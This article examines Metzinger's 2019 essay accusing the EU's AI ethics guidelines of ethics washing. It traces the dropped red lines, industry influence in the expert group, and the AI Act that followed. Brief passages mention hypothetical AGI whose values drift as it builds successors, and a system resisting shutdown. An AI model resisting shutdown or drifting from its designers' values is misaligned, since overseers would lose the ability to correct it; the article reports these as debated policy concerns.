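# Thomas Metzinger's "Ethics washing made in Europe" and the EU guidelines for trustworthy AI

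## The expert group, its guidelines and what Metzinger wrote

Thomas Metzinger's *Ethics washing made in Europe* is a newspaper essay about the European Union's ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI). The Berlin daily *Der Tagesspiegel* published it on 8 April 2019, the day a panel of 52 experts presented the guidelines in Brussels. Metzinger sat on the panel, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had appointed. He called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, but also a case of ethics washing, by which he meant that companies and governments hold ethical debates to delay or avoid binding rules. He complained that industry had too much influence on the discussion, that the panel's absolute prohibitions had disappeared, and that the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense. In 2024 the EU adopted a binding regulation on AI, the AI Act, so some of these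 charges can now be compared with what the EU did next.

### The group and its task

In April 2018 the Commission published a strategy for AI with three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group) came out of the third aim. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains why officials thought they needed it. She is a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, and she writes as a sympathetic insider. Denmark, Finland, Germany and the UK had already started their own work on AI ethics, as had Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai. A firm doing business across the EU could not easily tell which set of principles to follow. The Commission wanted one framework for the single market, and one more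 practical than another list of principles. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) describes the aim as an ethical level playing field across all member states.

The European Commission (2018) announced its plan on 9 March 2018. The guidelines were to cover fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and democracy, and to build on a statement that the Commission's standing advisory body on ethics issued the same day. Applications were open for a month. The members first met on 27 June, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

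The group had two documents to write. The first was a set of voluntary ethics guidelines for the people who build, deploy and use AI systems. The second, which came later, was a set of policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and national governments, including any advice on whether Europe needed new binding law.

The guidelines are not legally binding, so a company that ignores them faces no legal consequences. None of the Commission's roughly 700 expert groups can make law, and Smuha points out that in this case the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidance.

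The Commission set a tight timetable, with a first draft due within six months of the group's first meeting and a revised version three months later. The group published its draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments during a six-week consultation, and delivered the final text in March 2019. Smuha defends the outcome but concedes that nine months was very short for a group with two reports to write. She compares the expert group with another Commission group, on digital change and the labour market, which also had nine months but only nine members. Some of the heaviest criticism of the deadline came from members of the expert group.

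The members had planned to test the most practical chapter, a checklist for developers, on a few real cases before releasing it, but they ran out of time. Instead they proposed that the Commission run a pilot phase after publication, and organisations sent in feedback between June and December 2019. The European Commission dates the final checklist to July 2020, when the group's mandate ended. The policy and investment recommendations had come out in June 2019, about eleven weeks after Metzinger's essay.

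### What the Guidelines contain

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines) define trustworthy AI as lawful (complying with applicable laws), ethical (adhering to ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and socially. Robustness is included because an AI system can do harm even when the people behind it mean well. The group applied all three conditions to the people and processes around a system as well as to the software.

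Three chapters follow, moving from the abstract to the concrete. In the first, the group drew four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people should be able to understand how a system reaches its results). In the second, it derived seven requirements from those principles.

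| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication |
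| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility, participation of stakeholders |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability, social impact, effects on society and democracy |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, redress |

The third chapter is the checklist, which turns each requirement into questions for developers. The journalists Klöver and Fanta, whose report *No red lines* is otherwise hard on the Guidelines, found them remarkably concrete compared with earlier voluntary codes. Under the Guidelines, for example, developers should assess whether a system will affect rights such as freedom of expression before they start to build it.

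The requirements can conflict, and the group added a section on such trade-offs after the consultation. It wrote that developers should weigh the competing principles and document their decisions, but that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against anything else. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, developers should not proceed with the system in that form.

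The Guidelines end with examples of what AI could do for society and a list of "critical concerns". These concerns include AI systems that hide that they are AI, the tracking of individuals, and lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Metzinger had proposed a stronger term for such uses, "red lines", which meant that Europe would rule them out whatever their benefits.

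### The essay

Metzinger is a philosopher of mind at the University of Mainz who also works on the ethics of neurotechnology, AI and virtual reality. He represented Europe's universities in the expert group. He put the number he represented at about 800 in *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for academics.

He opens his essay by calling it really good news that Europe has taken the lead in the global debate on AI ethics. He calls the Guidelines a compromise he is not proud of, but says that the United States and China have nothing comparable. He and every other member had signed the document, and in the essay he does not ask the Commission to withdraw it.

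In the text that appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger also calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If an untrustworthy government has good, robust AI, he argues, it can only behave unethically more effectively. He also says that the talk of trustworthy AI is really about developing future markets, and that the ethics debates around it are "elegant public decorations" for a large investment strategy. A reader could accept his point about what "trustworthy" can mean without accepting his explanation of why people chose the word, or the reverse.

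He also criticizes the text of the Guidelines, which he calls lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague. He says that they violate elementary principles of rationality and pretend to knowledge that nobody has. His examples are long-term risks and explainability.

The group's members fought over long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed Metzinger and other members around the time of publication, report that a section on the subject was removed from the text. In it, Metzinger and others had warned of systems that might one day become so intelligent that they act independently, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger conceded to the two journalists that this is very unlikely, but he did not think that was a reason to ignore the risk. Other members thought the section went too far, and two of them, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi,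 threatened to leave the group if it stayed in. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members regard such developments as possible long-term risks and that many others find them unrealistic. Smuha likewise writes that nothing divided the group as much as artificial general intelligence (a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can) and artificial moral agents (systems that form their own moral judgments and act on them). Members were still arguing about them in the final hour of the last meeting before they adopted the Guidelines.

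Explainability is a more everyday problem. Many algorithms reach their results in ways people cannot follow, so someone denied a loan or welfare benefit because of such a result has trouble spotting an error and appealing. The group wrote in the Guidelines that people should be able to demand an explanation whenever an AI system has a major effect on their lives. Metzinger objects that this covers up a hard problem with rhetoric. Klöver and Fanta make a similar point more gently. They write that developers can make systems more explainable, but the systems then become somewhat less accurate, and researchers have not yet found an acceptable solution.

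Metzinger's charge about the red lines drew the most attention. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define what Europe should never do with AI. They held workshops and drew up a list. By his account, industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document, and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Metzinger concluded that the Guidelines no longer contain any non-negotiable principles, even though people should not negotiate over fundamental rights.

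In the essay, Metzinger describes this as part of a wider pattern in which industry keeps ethics debates going to gain time, distract the public, and hold off or at least slow effective regulation. He told Klöver and Fanta that politicians also sometimes put on this theatre of ethics instead of regulating, and he asked for rules that are binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate.

Metzinger thinks the new European Commission, due to take office later in 2019, still could write convincing red lines. He rules out the United States, which he considers morally discredited under Donald Trump. He grants that China has many well-meaning people and a state strong enough to enforce any safety rule, but he does not expect real ethics from a government that uses AI for mass surveillance of 1.4 billion citizens. That leaves Europe with what he calls a historical responsibility. He still wanted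 both countries to join an eventual agreement. In the interviews he described the Guidelines as a possible first draft of a global standard, and warned that without China and the United States the research would move to wherever it was unrestricted.

Metzinger softens his criticism again towards the end, in a passage that Haggstrom (2019) quotes at length in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He calls the legal anchoring of the Guidelines in European fundamental rights values excellent and the first selection of abstract principles at least acceptable. But he says the normative substance one level down, in the long-term risks, the concrete applications and the case studies, had been "destroyed". Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger on passages for the Guidelines that were left out of the final version, and he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

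Metzinger ends the essay by saying that the first step is good, but that universities and civil society must now take the discussion back from industry, because the chance to steer the future of AI will be gone within a few years. Ten days after the essay was published, Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported his warning that technology firms were paying for academic work on AI ethics to create an illusion of action.

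### What he had said in March

On 19 March 2019, almost three weeks before the essay came out, Metzinger spoke on a panel at the European Parliament. His slides (Metzinger, 2019) already contained most of the essay in note form. It was the second day of the expert group's last meeting before it adopted the Guidelines, and the group was due to deliver them the next day.

He listed four criticisms of the Guidelines under the heading "Bad News". Industry strongly dominated them. They had no real normative substance at the level of concrete recommendations, and he gave red lines as the example. They left many issues unsolved, among them artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness and explicability, which he thought the group had glossed over with words like "traceability" and "auditability", and they were short-sighted. On another slide he wrote that there were no non-negotiable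 red lines any more, and that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off is available. The main charge missing from the slides is his objection to the label "trustworthy AI". The closest he came was the heading "Trustworthy HLEG?", where he applied the word to the expert group itself.

Under "Good News" he also praised the Guidelines as much better than anything China or the USA had, and as an excellent first step towards a second phase of discussion. So he had already combined approval with attack for an audience at the Parliament, while the group was still finishing its work, before he did the same for newspaper readers in the April essay.

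The slides are more specific about remedies than the essay is. Metzinger asked for a new generation of experts trained in the applied ethics of AI, and for work on the Guidelines to continue at a "less biased and more professional" level, by which he meant academic. He also wanted ways of getting the results to the public and into schools and universities. To pay for this, he proposed setting aside 12.5% of "the investment" for a European Ethics Hub and a teaching network across all European universities. He did not specify which investment. If he meant the 20 billion euros that, according to Klöver and Fanta, the EU had announced for AI, the share would be 2.5 billion euros, and much of it would have gone to the universities he was there to represent.

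## What happened to the red lines

Metzinger's charge about the red lines is the easiest part of his essay to check because enough of the earlier wording survives. Klöver and Fanta give four examples of what he and Bergmann wanted to rule out: research on autonomous weapon systems, Chinese-style citizen scoring (rating people's general conduct or character), automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

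Some version of their list got into a working draft, which leaked. Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in the expert group's workshops, described the leaked draft when the official one came out. The leaked draft had a section headed "Red Lines for the application of AI", with a non-exhaustive list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". Freshfields quotes those two phrases but not the list.

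The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, released for consultation on 18 December 2018, replaced the red lines with "Critical concerns raised by AI". It kept all four subjects and added a fifth entry on longer-term risks. But in a notice at the top, the members admitted that they had not agreed on how far these areas raise concerns at all. They asked the public for views and warned that they might later shorten the list. The summary for practitioners advises them to "remain vigilant" about these uses, which is much weaker than saying they "should not happen".

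The consultation cannot explain the change, because the people and organisations who sent in comments were responding to the softened version. The expert group's members made the change themselves, some time before 18 December. Metzinger blames the industry representatives. The notice is consistent with his account of a fight, but it does not show who was on which side.

### The December and April texts compared

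The group revised all four entries between December and April, and some of them came out stricter.

| Use | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapon systems | Fundamental ethical concerns, such as an uncontrollable arms race; support for the European Parliament's resolution; a remark that such weapons can also reduce collateral damage | The same concerns and the same support, without the remark about collateral damage |
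| Citizen scoring | General scoring of people's morals by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy | The same warning, now also for private actors; any scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair |
| Identification without consent | Strong concerns unless existing law or "the protection of core values" clearly warrants it; the default assumption is that the person has not consented | Existing law must clearly warrant it; where the legal basis is consent, the consent must be meaningful and verified |
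| Covert AI | People always have to know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine | People should always know; developers could use clear disclaimers, for example |

The entry on identification is stricter in one respect. Under the December version, a company or a police force could have appealed to "core values", which could mean almost anything, whereas under the April version it needed a law. The entry on covert AI hardly changed and kept an odd loophole. Developers can either tell people that they are talking to a machine or make it possible for them to ask, but someone who suspects nothing will not ask.

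The group removed a flat prohibition on citizen scoring. The draft's chapter on fundamental rights said that citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government", but the matching paragraph of the Guidelines does not. The sentence conflicted with the draft's own entry on scoring five pages later, where the members objected "especially" to scoring that is disproportionate or has no legitimate purpose, which left room for proportionate scoring with a legitimate purpose. The group could have resolved the conflict by making the entry as strict as the sentence, but it dropped the "never" and widened the weaker entry to cover companies.

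Autonomous weapons are the hardest case for Metzinger. In both versions, the group backs the European Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018. Petitjean, in *"Prudent" guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, reported from an advance copy that this meant supporting a common EU position and an internationally negotiated, legally binding instrument to ban such weapons. The group also cut the draft's most awkward sentence, which suggested that these weapons might selectively save children. So the Guidelines do endorse a ban, but only governments could act on it, and the Guidelines do not instruct companies to stop developing such weapons.

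The group kept all four subjects but stopped treating the uses as red lines in Metzinger's sense, which are absolute limits that cannot be weighed against other considerations. In the introduction to the December list, the members wrote that "a balance must thus be considered" between what people can do with AI and what they should do.

### The limits that survived

On one point, conflicts between principles, the Guidelines are stricter than the December draft. In the draft, the group wrote that "there is no set way to deal with such trade-offs" and advised developers to go back to the underlying rights and bring in an ethics expert. Commenters wanted more guidance. According to Smuha, the group responded by adding a passage on trade-offs, which treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and includes an instruction not to proceed without an acceptable trade-off.

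Metzinger's statement that the Guidelines no longer contain any non-negotiable principles is therefore wrong as worded. He almost certainly knew the passage on trade-offs, since one of his slides from March makes nearly the same point.

Metzinger is still right on a narrower point. The Guidelines treat human dignity as an absolute principle, but none of the four entries names a use that violates it in every case. Suppose a city council wants to score its residents on how well they behave. The list that Metzinger and Bergmann drew up rules this out. Under the Guidelines, the council has to decide for itself whether the scheme would violate human dignity, and it could decide in good faith that a mild version would not.

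The softer approach has some merit. The members noted in the draft that automatic identification is sometimes desirable, such as for detecting fraud, money laundering or the financing of terrorism, and that schools and driving licence systems already score people for limited purposes. A ban on all automated identification, or on everything that could count as scoring, would have covered these uses too. This is a good reason to define the red lines carefully, but it does little to justify having none.

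### The long-term risks

The group attached a separate notice to the fifth entry in the December draft, on "potential longer-term concerns", in which it called the sub-section "highly controversial". The entry's reasoning is that some future developments may be very unlikely but could do so much harm that it is worth spending money now to understand them better.

The draft gives three examples, with most of the argument in the footnotes. The first is artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that have subjective experiences. The members conceded that no theory of consciousness is widely accepted, but wrote that conscious machines could suffer in large numbers and might need rights. They added that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build them. The second is the artificial moral agent, which would make it harder to keep humans responsible. The third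 is an artificial general intelligence that builds ever more powerful successors. The members wrote that even if its designers had carefully given it human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived the process.

Almost all of this is gone from the Guidelines. The section's heading remains, with a short paragraph in which the group calls for regular assessments of long-term concerns. The group names these concerns only in a footnote, which says that people disagree about them but doesn't explain what the worries were. Klöver and Fanta therefore go slightly too far when they write that the section disappeared completely, as does Metzinger when he complains that the Guidelines "ignore long-term risks".

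Industry is less likely to be responsible here. Dignum and Floridi, who reportedly threatened to leave over the section, are both academics. Klöver and Fanta quote neither of them, so their side of the story is missing. But Smuha's account supports the same reading, since she writes that opinions on artificial general intelligence often did not divide by stakeholder group. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment. They disagreed about whether these scenarios were real enough to count, and the public comments split the same way.

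Dignum has since taken a similar position. In her letter to the Guardian, the first letter in Dignum, Robinson and Skidmore's *AI Consciousness is a Red Herring in the Safety Debate* (2026), she argues that talk of conscious AI distracts from more pressing questions of governance. She thinks people should treat a system's resistance to being switched off as a matter of design, not as evidence of consciousness. The letter is not about the events of 2019, but it makes it easy to believe that she objected to the section because she thought it was mistaken.

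### From concerns to prohibitions

The expert group returned to the forbidden uses in its June 2019 policy and investment recommendations, which were written for lawmakers and were blunter than the Guidelines. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the experts opposed mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens. Boing Boing ran the headline *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). Smuha adds that the group asked the EU to explore binding rules for all the critical concerns in the Guidelines. It also asked lawmakers to consider making traceability, auditability and advance oversight compulsory for systems that can seriously affect people's lives.

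Within three months, the same panel had gone from advising vigilance to asking for prohibitions. One could read this as a division of labour, since red lines would have stopped people only if they were in a statute, not in voluntary guidelines. On that reading, Metzinger should not have looked for them in the guidelines.

Metzinger was not the only member of the expert group who thought something was missing. According to Boing Boing, Fanny Hidvegi, a policy analyst at the digital rights organisation Access Now, found the June recommendations too vague and said they lacked "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms". Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability*, an earlier response to the Guidelines, had urged the Commission to set red lines that would keep AI out of certain areas altogether.

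He had expected that only the next Commission could supply it. That Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, treats the proposal as an example of how ethical norms can become binding law without a treaty between states. Article 5 of the version the EU adopted in 2024 lists forbidden practices, which BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act* sums up as harmful manipulation, social scoring and biometric surveillance. The four uses from the original list fared very differently.

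Citizen scoring is the clearest success. Article 5 bars public authorities and companies from rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment that is unrelated to the context in which the data arose, or that is unjustified or disproportionate. The prohibition is backed by heavy fines, but its wording is closer to the Guidelines' language of justification and proportion than to the "never" of the December draft.

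The Act has several narrower bans related to identification. Police may not use live facial recognition or similar biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as searching for victims of trafficking, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or finding suspects in certain serious crimes. Nobody may build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not ban identification in general, so whether a shop may use facial recognition on its customers depends on data protection law.

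The AI Act does not prohibit covert AI, but Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement is firmer than what the group had asked for in the Guidelines, and it applies even if nobody asks.

None of the Act's prohibitions is quite a red line in Metzinger's sense, because the exceptions for the police are the kind of weighing he wanted to exclude. The prohibitions still differ from critical concerns in an important way, because legislators did the weighing in advance and a developer who disagrees with the result cannot redo it.

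### Autonomous weapons and the United Nations

The AI Act does not regulate autonomous weapons, because it excludes AI systems that states or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators justified the exclusion on the grounds that national security is a matter for the member states and that international law is the better framework for regulating the use of lethal force. The first item on Metzinger and Bergmann's list therefore depends on talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

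The talks have gone on for more than a decade. Burri traces them to a report that Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published in 2012, and to the campaign against "killer robots" that grew around it. He notes that the diplomats concentrated on physical weapons and left out cyberweapons, so AI received little attention for a long time.

A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty and followed the session, had mixed feelings about the result. The final report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened it. The experts removed references to design and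 development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the legal basis from international law in general to the laws of war. The Guidelines use several of the terms that were removed.

Support for a treaty has nevertheless grown. Human Rights Watch counts 76 states that want to start negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 are parties to the convention. They form a majority, but the convention works by consensus, so they cannot force the others to negotiate. Human Rights Watch called the review conference in November 2026 the decisive moment for states to adopt a negotiating mandate. A mandate would only start negotiations, and states would still have to agree on the binding ban that the expert group endorsed in 2019.

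## Whether industry dominated the group and used ethics to delay law

Metzinger argues that the red lines are missing because companies had too much power in the expert group. He also claims, more broadly, that industry keeps ethical debates going to delay law. Counting the group's members can partly test the first claim. The claim about delay is harder to test because it depends on what people intended.

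### Who sat in the group

On a slide from March 2019, Metzinger divided the 52 members into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and noted that only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta add the trade associations to the companies and get 26 industry representatives, half the group. They also count four ethicists and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The figure of ten is probably too high. The categories on the slide add up to 52, so the three trade associations must be among the other 29 members, most likely under civil society. Removing them would leave civil society with about seven seats.

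EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), an investigation by a Brussels news site, has a different total.

| Category | Metzinger's slide, 2019 | EUobserver, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 23 (companies only) | 26 |
| Academia | 19 | 21 |
| Civil society | 10 | 6 |
| Public agencies | no separate category | 3 |
| Total | 52 | 56 |

EUobserver does not explain why it counts 56 members, but it probably included people who joined as replacements. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, got a seat only after one of its member unions withdrew to make room. Either way, business had about half the seats.

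Some companies were also represented more than once. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to the trade association Digitaleurope, which had its own seat. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

The Commission's defence is that it chose members for expertise and diversity. Smuha says that the members came from 28 countries and that 44% were women. She also argues that companies had to be included because they would apply the guidelines. This is a good reason to include companies, but it does not explain why they needed half the seats. In the passage Smuha quotes, the Commission's selection rules required a balance of gender, age and geographic origin, but not of interests. According to EUobserver, internal documents show that the Commission originally planned for more civil society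 experts and fewer companies.

Molavi Vasse'i (2019), a lawyer who took part in the Commission's public forum on AI, answered Smuha in the same law journal two months later. In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, she objects that diversity depends on the balance of voices as well as who is present.

EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to big technology companies. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford had received money from Google and Microsoft, and another member, Andrea Renda, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both said the money had not influenced their work. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because academics critical of the companies are less likely to apply for the posts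 they fund. But funding is a poor guide to how a particular member behaved. Access Now also takes money from technology companies, and it pushed for regulation and red lines.

### The power to object

Like Metzinger, Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, blames industry for the loss of the red lines. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry members, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, played down the risks of AI. Bonefeld-Dahl is the head of Digitaleurope, whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Pachl says that Bonefeld-Dahl made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

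Three years later, Metzinger gave EUobserver more detail, saying that Ala-Pietilä told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses and that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed in. Metzinger and Pachl both lost this argument, so neither is a neutral witness, but their accounts are consistent.

Digitaleurope welcomed the Guidelines on the day they were published. In its statement, *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called them a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced them. She particularly welcomed the pilot phase as a way to "avoid unforeseen consequences of policy making", and did not mention red lines. The statement is weak evidence, since she had helped to lead the work on the checklist and was unlikely to attack it.

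Smuha replies that the procedure ruled out domination. The group had to adopt its documents by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but nobody did. She adds that, as with artificial general intelligence, there was no clear split between stakeholder groups over whether to include a principle of beneficence (roughly, that AI should do good).

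This is a good answer to the charge that companies outvoted everyone else, but Metzinger and Pachl describe companies refusing to agree. Under a consensus rule, a prohibition needs everyone's agreement, so a single member can keep it out by continuing to object. The rule therefore favours whoever prefers the weaker text, and it makes a threat to walk out more effective.

Smuha notes that the standard rules for such groups allow a vote when members cannot reach consensus, but voting might not have changed much. Industry representatives held 26 of the 52 seats, so if they had voted together, they could have blocked anything that needed a simple majority, although they could not have passed anything alone.

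Other members had the same power to object, and Dignum and Floridi reportedly used it over the long-term risks. Metzinger could have refused to sign a text without red lines, but he signed it and then published what amounts to a dissenting opinion in a newspaper. However, his signature does not show that he agreed with everything, because the first page of the Guidelines states that members do not necessarily endorse every statement in them.

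Smuha does not say how the members divided over the red lines, which is what Metzinger's charge is about. The best evidence that they did not divide neatly into industry and everyone else is that Bergmann, who worked for Zalando, helped draw up the list.

Industry also lost some arguments. EUobserver reports that Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's own ethics principles into the Guidelines, and that other members angrily refused. Industry representatives probably got the red lines removed, but it is less clear that they controlled the rest of the document, and the expert group asked for binding rules in June 2019.

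### What ethics washing means

Metzinger's slides define ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or substitute for regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, had used the term a year earlier and credited it to Chris Marsden, who had spoken at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, a month before the expert group first met.

Wagner was already worried about the Commission's guidelines. The Commission had announced that the guidelines would build on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asked why it did not simply call for implementing those rights. The Charter is law, but nobody can go to court to enforce a right that exists only in voluntary guidelines. Wagner feared that the Commission would make such principles binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly.

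Smuha writes that some people who commented on the December draft thought the draft confused ethics with law and, at worst, suggested ethics washing. The group set up a small legal task force in response. The definition of trustworthy AI now lists "lawful" and "ethical" separately, and the Guidelines state that they are not meant to replace regulation or deter anyone from introducing it.

Molavi Vasse'i still found the result confusing. She argues that if the same requirement is a binding law in one document and a voluntary principle in another, companies may conclude that the law has become weaker. She also criticizes the Commission's AI forum. Its first assembly, in June 2019, included a panel on regulation called "50 shades of self-regulation", which Renda moderated. Molavi Vasse'i says that most of the panellists criticized self-regulation, but that Renda left this out of his public summary.

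According to Metzinger, companies offer principles, committees and research institutes, and politicians can then point to this work in progress and put off legislation. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, he called it entirely rational for companies to avoid laws in this way and said that they also openly threaten to leave Europe if it regulates.

Klöver and Fanta report a possible example from inside the group, where discussion of laws stopped in November 2018 over fears that the Guidelines would not be ready in time. The two journalists point out that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The June 2019 recommendations still came out on schedule, but the interruption may have made them worse, since Pachl later called the part on regulation "rather watered-down".

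Metzinger's favourite example was the Technical University of Munich, which accepted 7.5 million dollars from Facebook early in 2019 to found a research centre on AI ethics. He told Times Higher Education that the university had greatly damaged its reputation and that nobody believed Facebook was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the head of the centre, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook. He also argued that what matters for ethics is the outcome, even if people question a company's motives.

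Lütge's reply is partly reasonable, since research can be good whoever pays for it. But the outcome includes which questions the centre's researchers choose to study, and the donation could influence that choice even without formal obligations. Metzinger, however, did not name any law that the donation had delayed. The centre shows only that a company had bought a place in the ethics debate, which is the first step in the mechanism he described.

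### How scholars have used the case

The essay became a standard example in academic writing on ethics washing. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, calls it a particularly striking account of the practice. He compares the removal of the red lines to a meeting of biologists at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s. The public was calling for a say in genetic engineering, and the organisers kept the most controversial subjects, biological warfare and human genetic engineering, off the agenda. The biologists then presented the remaining issues as a technical problem that only they could judge.

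The comparison holds only in part, because the expert group kept the discussion of controversial uses of AI in the Guidelines, though in weaker terms. Green relies on Metzinger for what happened in the group, and Molavi Vasse'i largely does too, so their articles do not add independent evidence about it.

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warned in 2020 that criticism of ethics washing was turning into "ethics bashing". She meant that critics had begun to reduce ethics to ethics boards and self-regulation schemes, and so to dismiss moral philosophy along with them. Her criticism does not apply to Metzinger, who wanted universities to do more ethics work and objected to who was in charge of it.

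Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, accepts that ethics is worth defending. But he thinks its defenders have missed that if companies can misuse ethics so easily, the usual method of writing lists of principles may be flawed. He would rather begin with questions from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss, such as who does what to whom, and for whose benefit.

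For the expert group, these questions concern the Commission as much as Digitaleurope. The Commission picked the members, set the deadline and decided that the first document would be voluntary. Smuha cites that last decision in the group's defence and thinks people who object to voluntary guidelines should not complain to the group. Her defence moves the charge of ethics washing from the members to the Commission. She argues more convincingly that the Commission asked the same group for advice on new laws and never promised to hold off legislating in the meantime.

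### Whether the law came late

The Commission did not stop at the Guidelines, as it could have if it had wanted ethics to replace law. Smuha noted in August 2019 that its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. She took office on 1 December 2019. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published policy options for consultation in a White Paper, but did not yet propose a law.

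In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who was also a member of the expert group, attacked the Commission's White Paper. Tagesspiegel Background published the English version, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two months after the White Paper came out. The two philosophers complained that the Commission had published the White Paper without waiting for the group's final results and had not even sent them a copy, so they learned of it from the press. They also objected that it ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, did not mention autonomous weapons, and dropped almost all substantive ethics. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had never been more than a fig leaf.

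The article fits the theory of ethics washing less well than it first appears. It calls the White Paper too vague and noncommittal, but also "too soon". It describes a compulsory assessment of AI systems before sale as the White Paper's strongest proposal, but objects that this covered only "high-risk" sectors and would let other harmful systems through. So the Commission was moving towards binding rules and had stopped waiting for its ethicists. A government using ethics to delay law would have given them more time. The article is better evidence that the Commission did not take its ethicists seriously, whether or not it had used them to stall.

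The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year after von der Leyen's 100 days ended. EUobserver reports that the Commission used five of the group's seven requirements in the proposal. In a footnote, the Commission dismissed environmental and social wellbeing as too vague for a legal act. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

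| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The expert group's Guidelines |
| February 2020 | White Paper |
| April 2021 | Proposal for the AI Act |
| July 2024 | Publication of the adopted Act |
| February 2025 | Prohibitions start to apply |
| August 2026 | Most other rules start to apply |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

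The EU decided on the last two postponements in 2026. According to the European Parliament's June press release *AI Act* (2026), members approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to prevent legal uncertainty. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval at the end of that month. The same amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI tools that create fake nude images.

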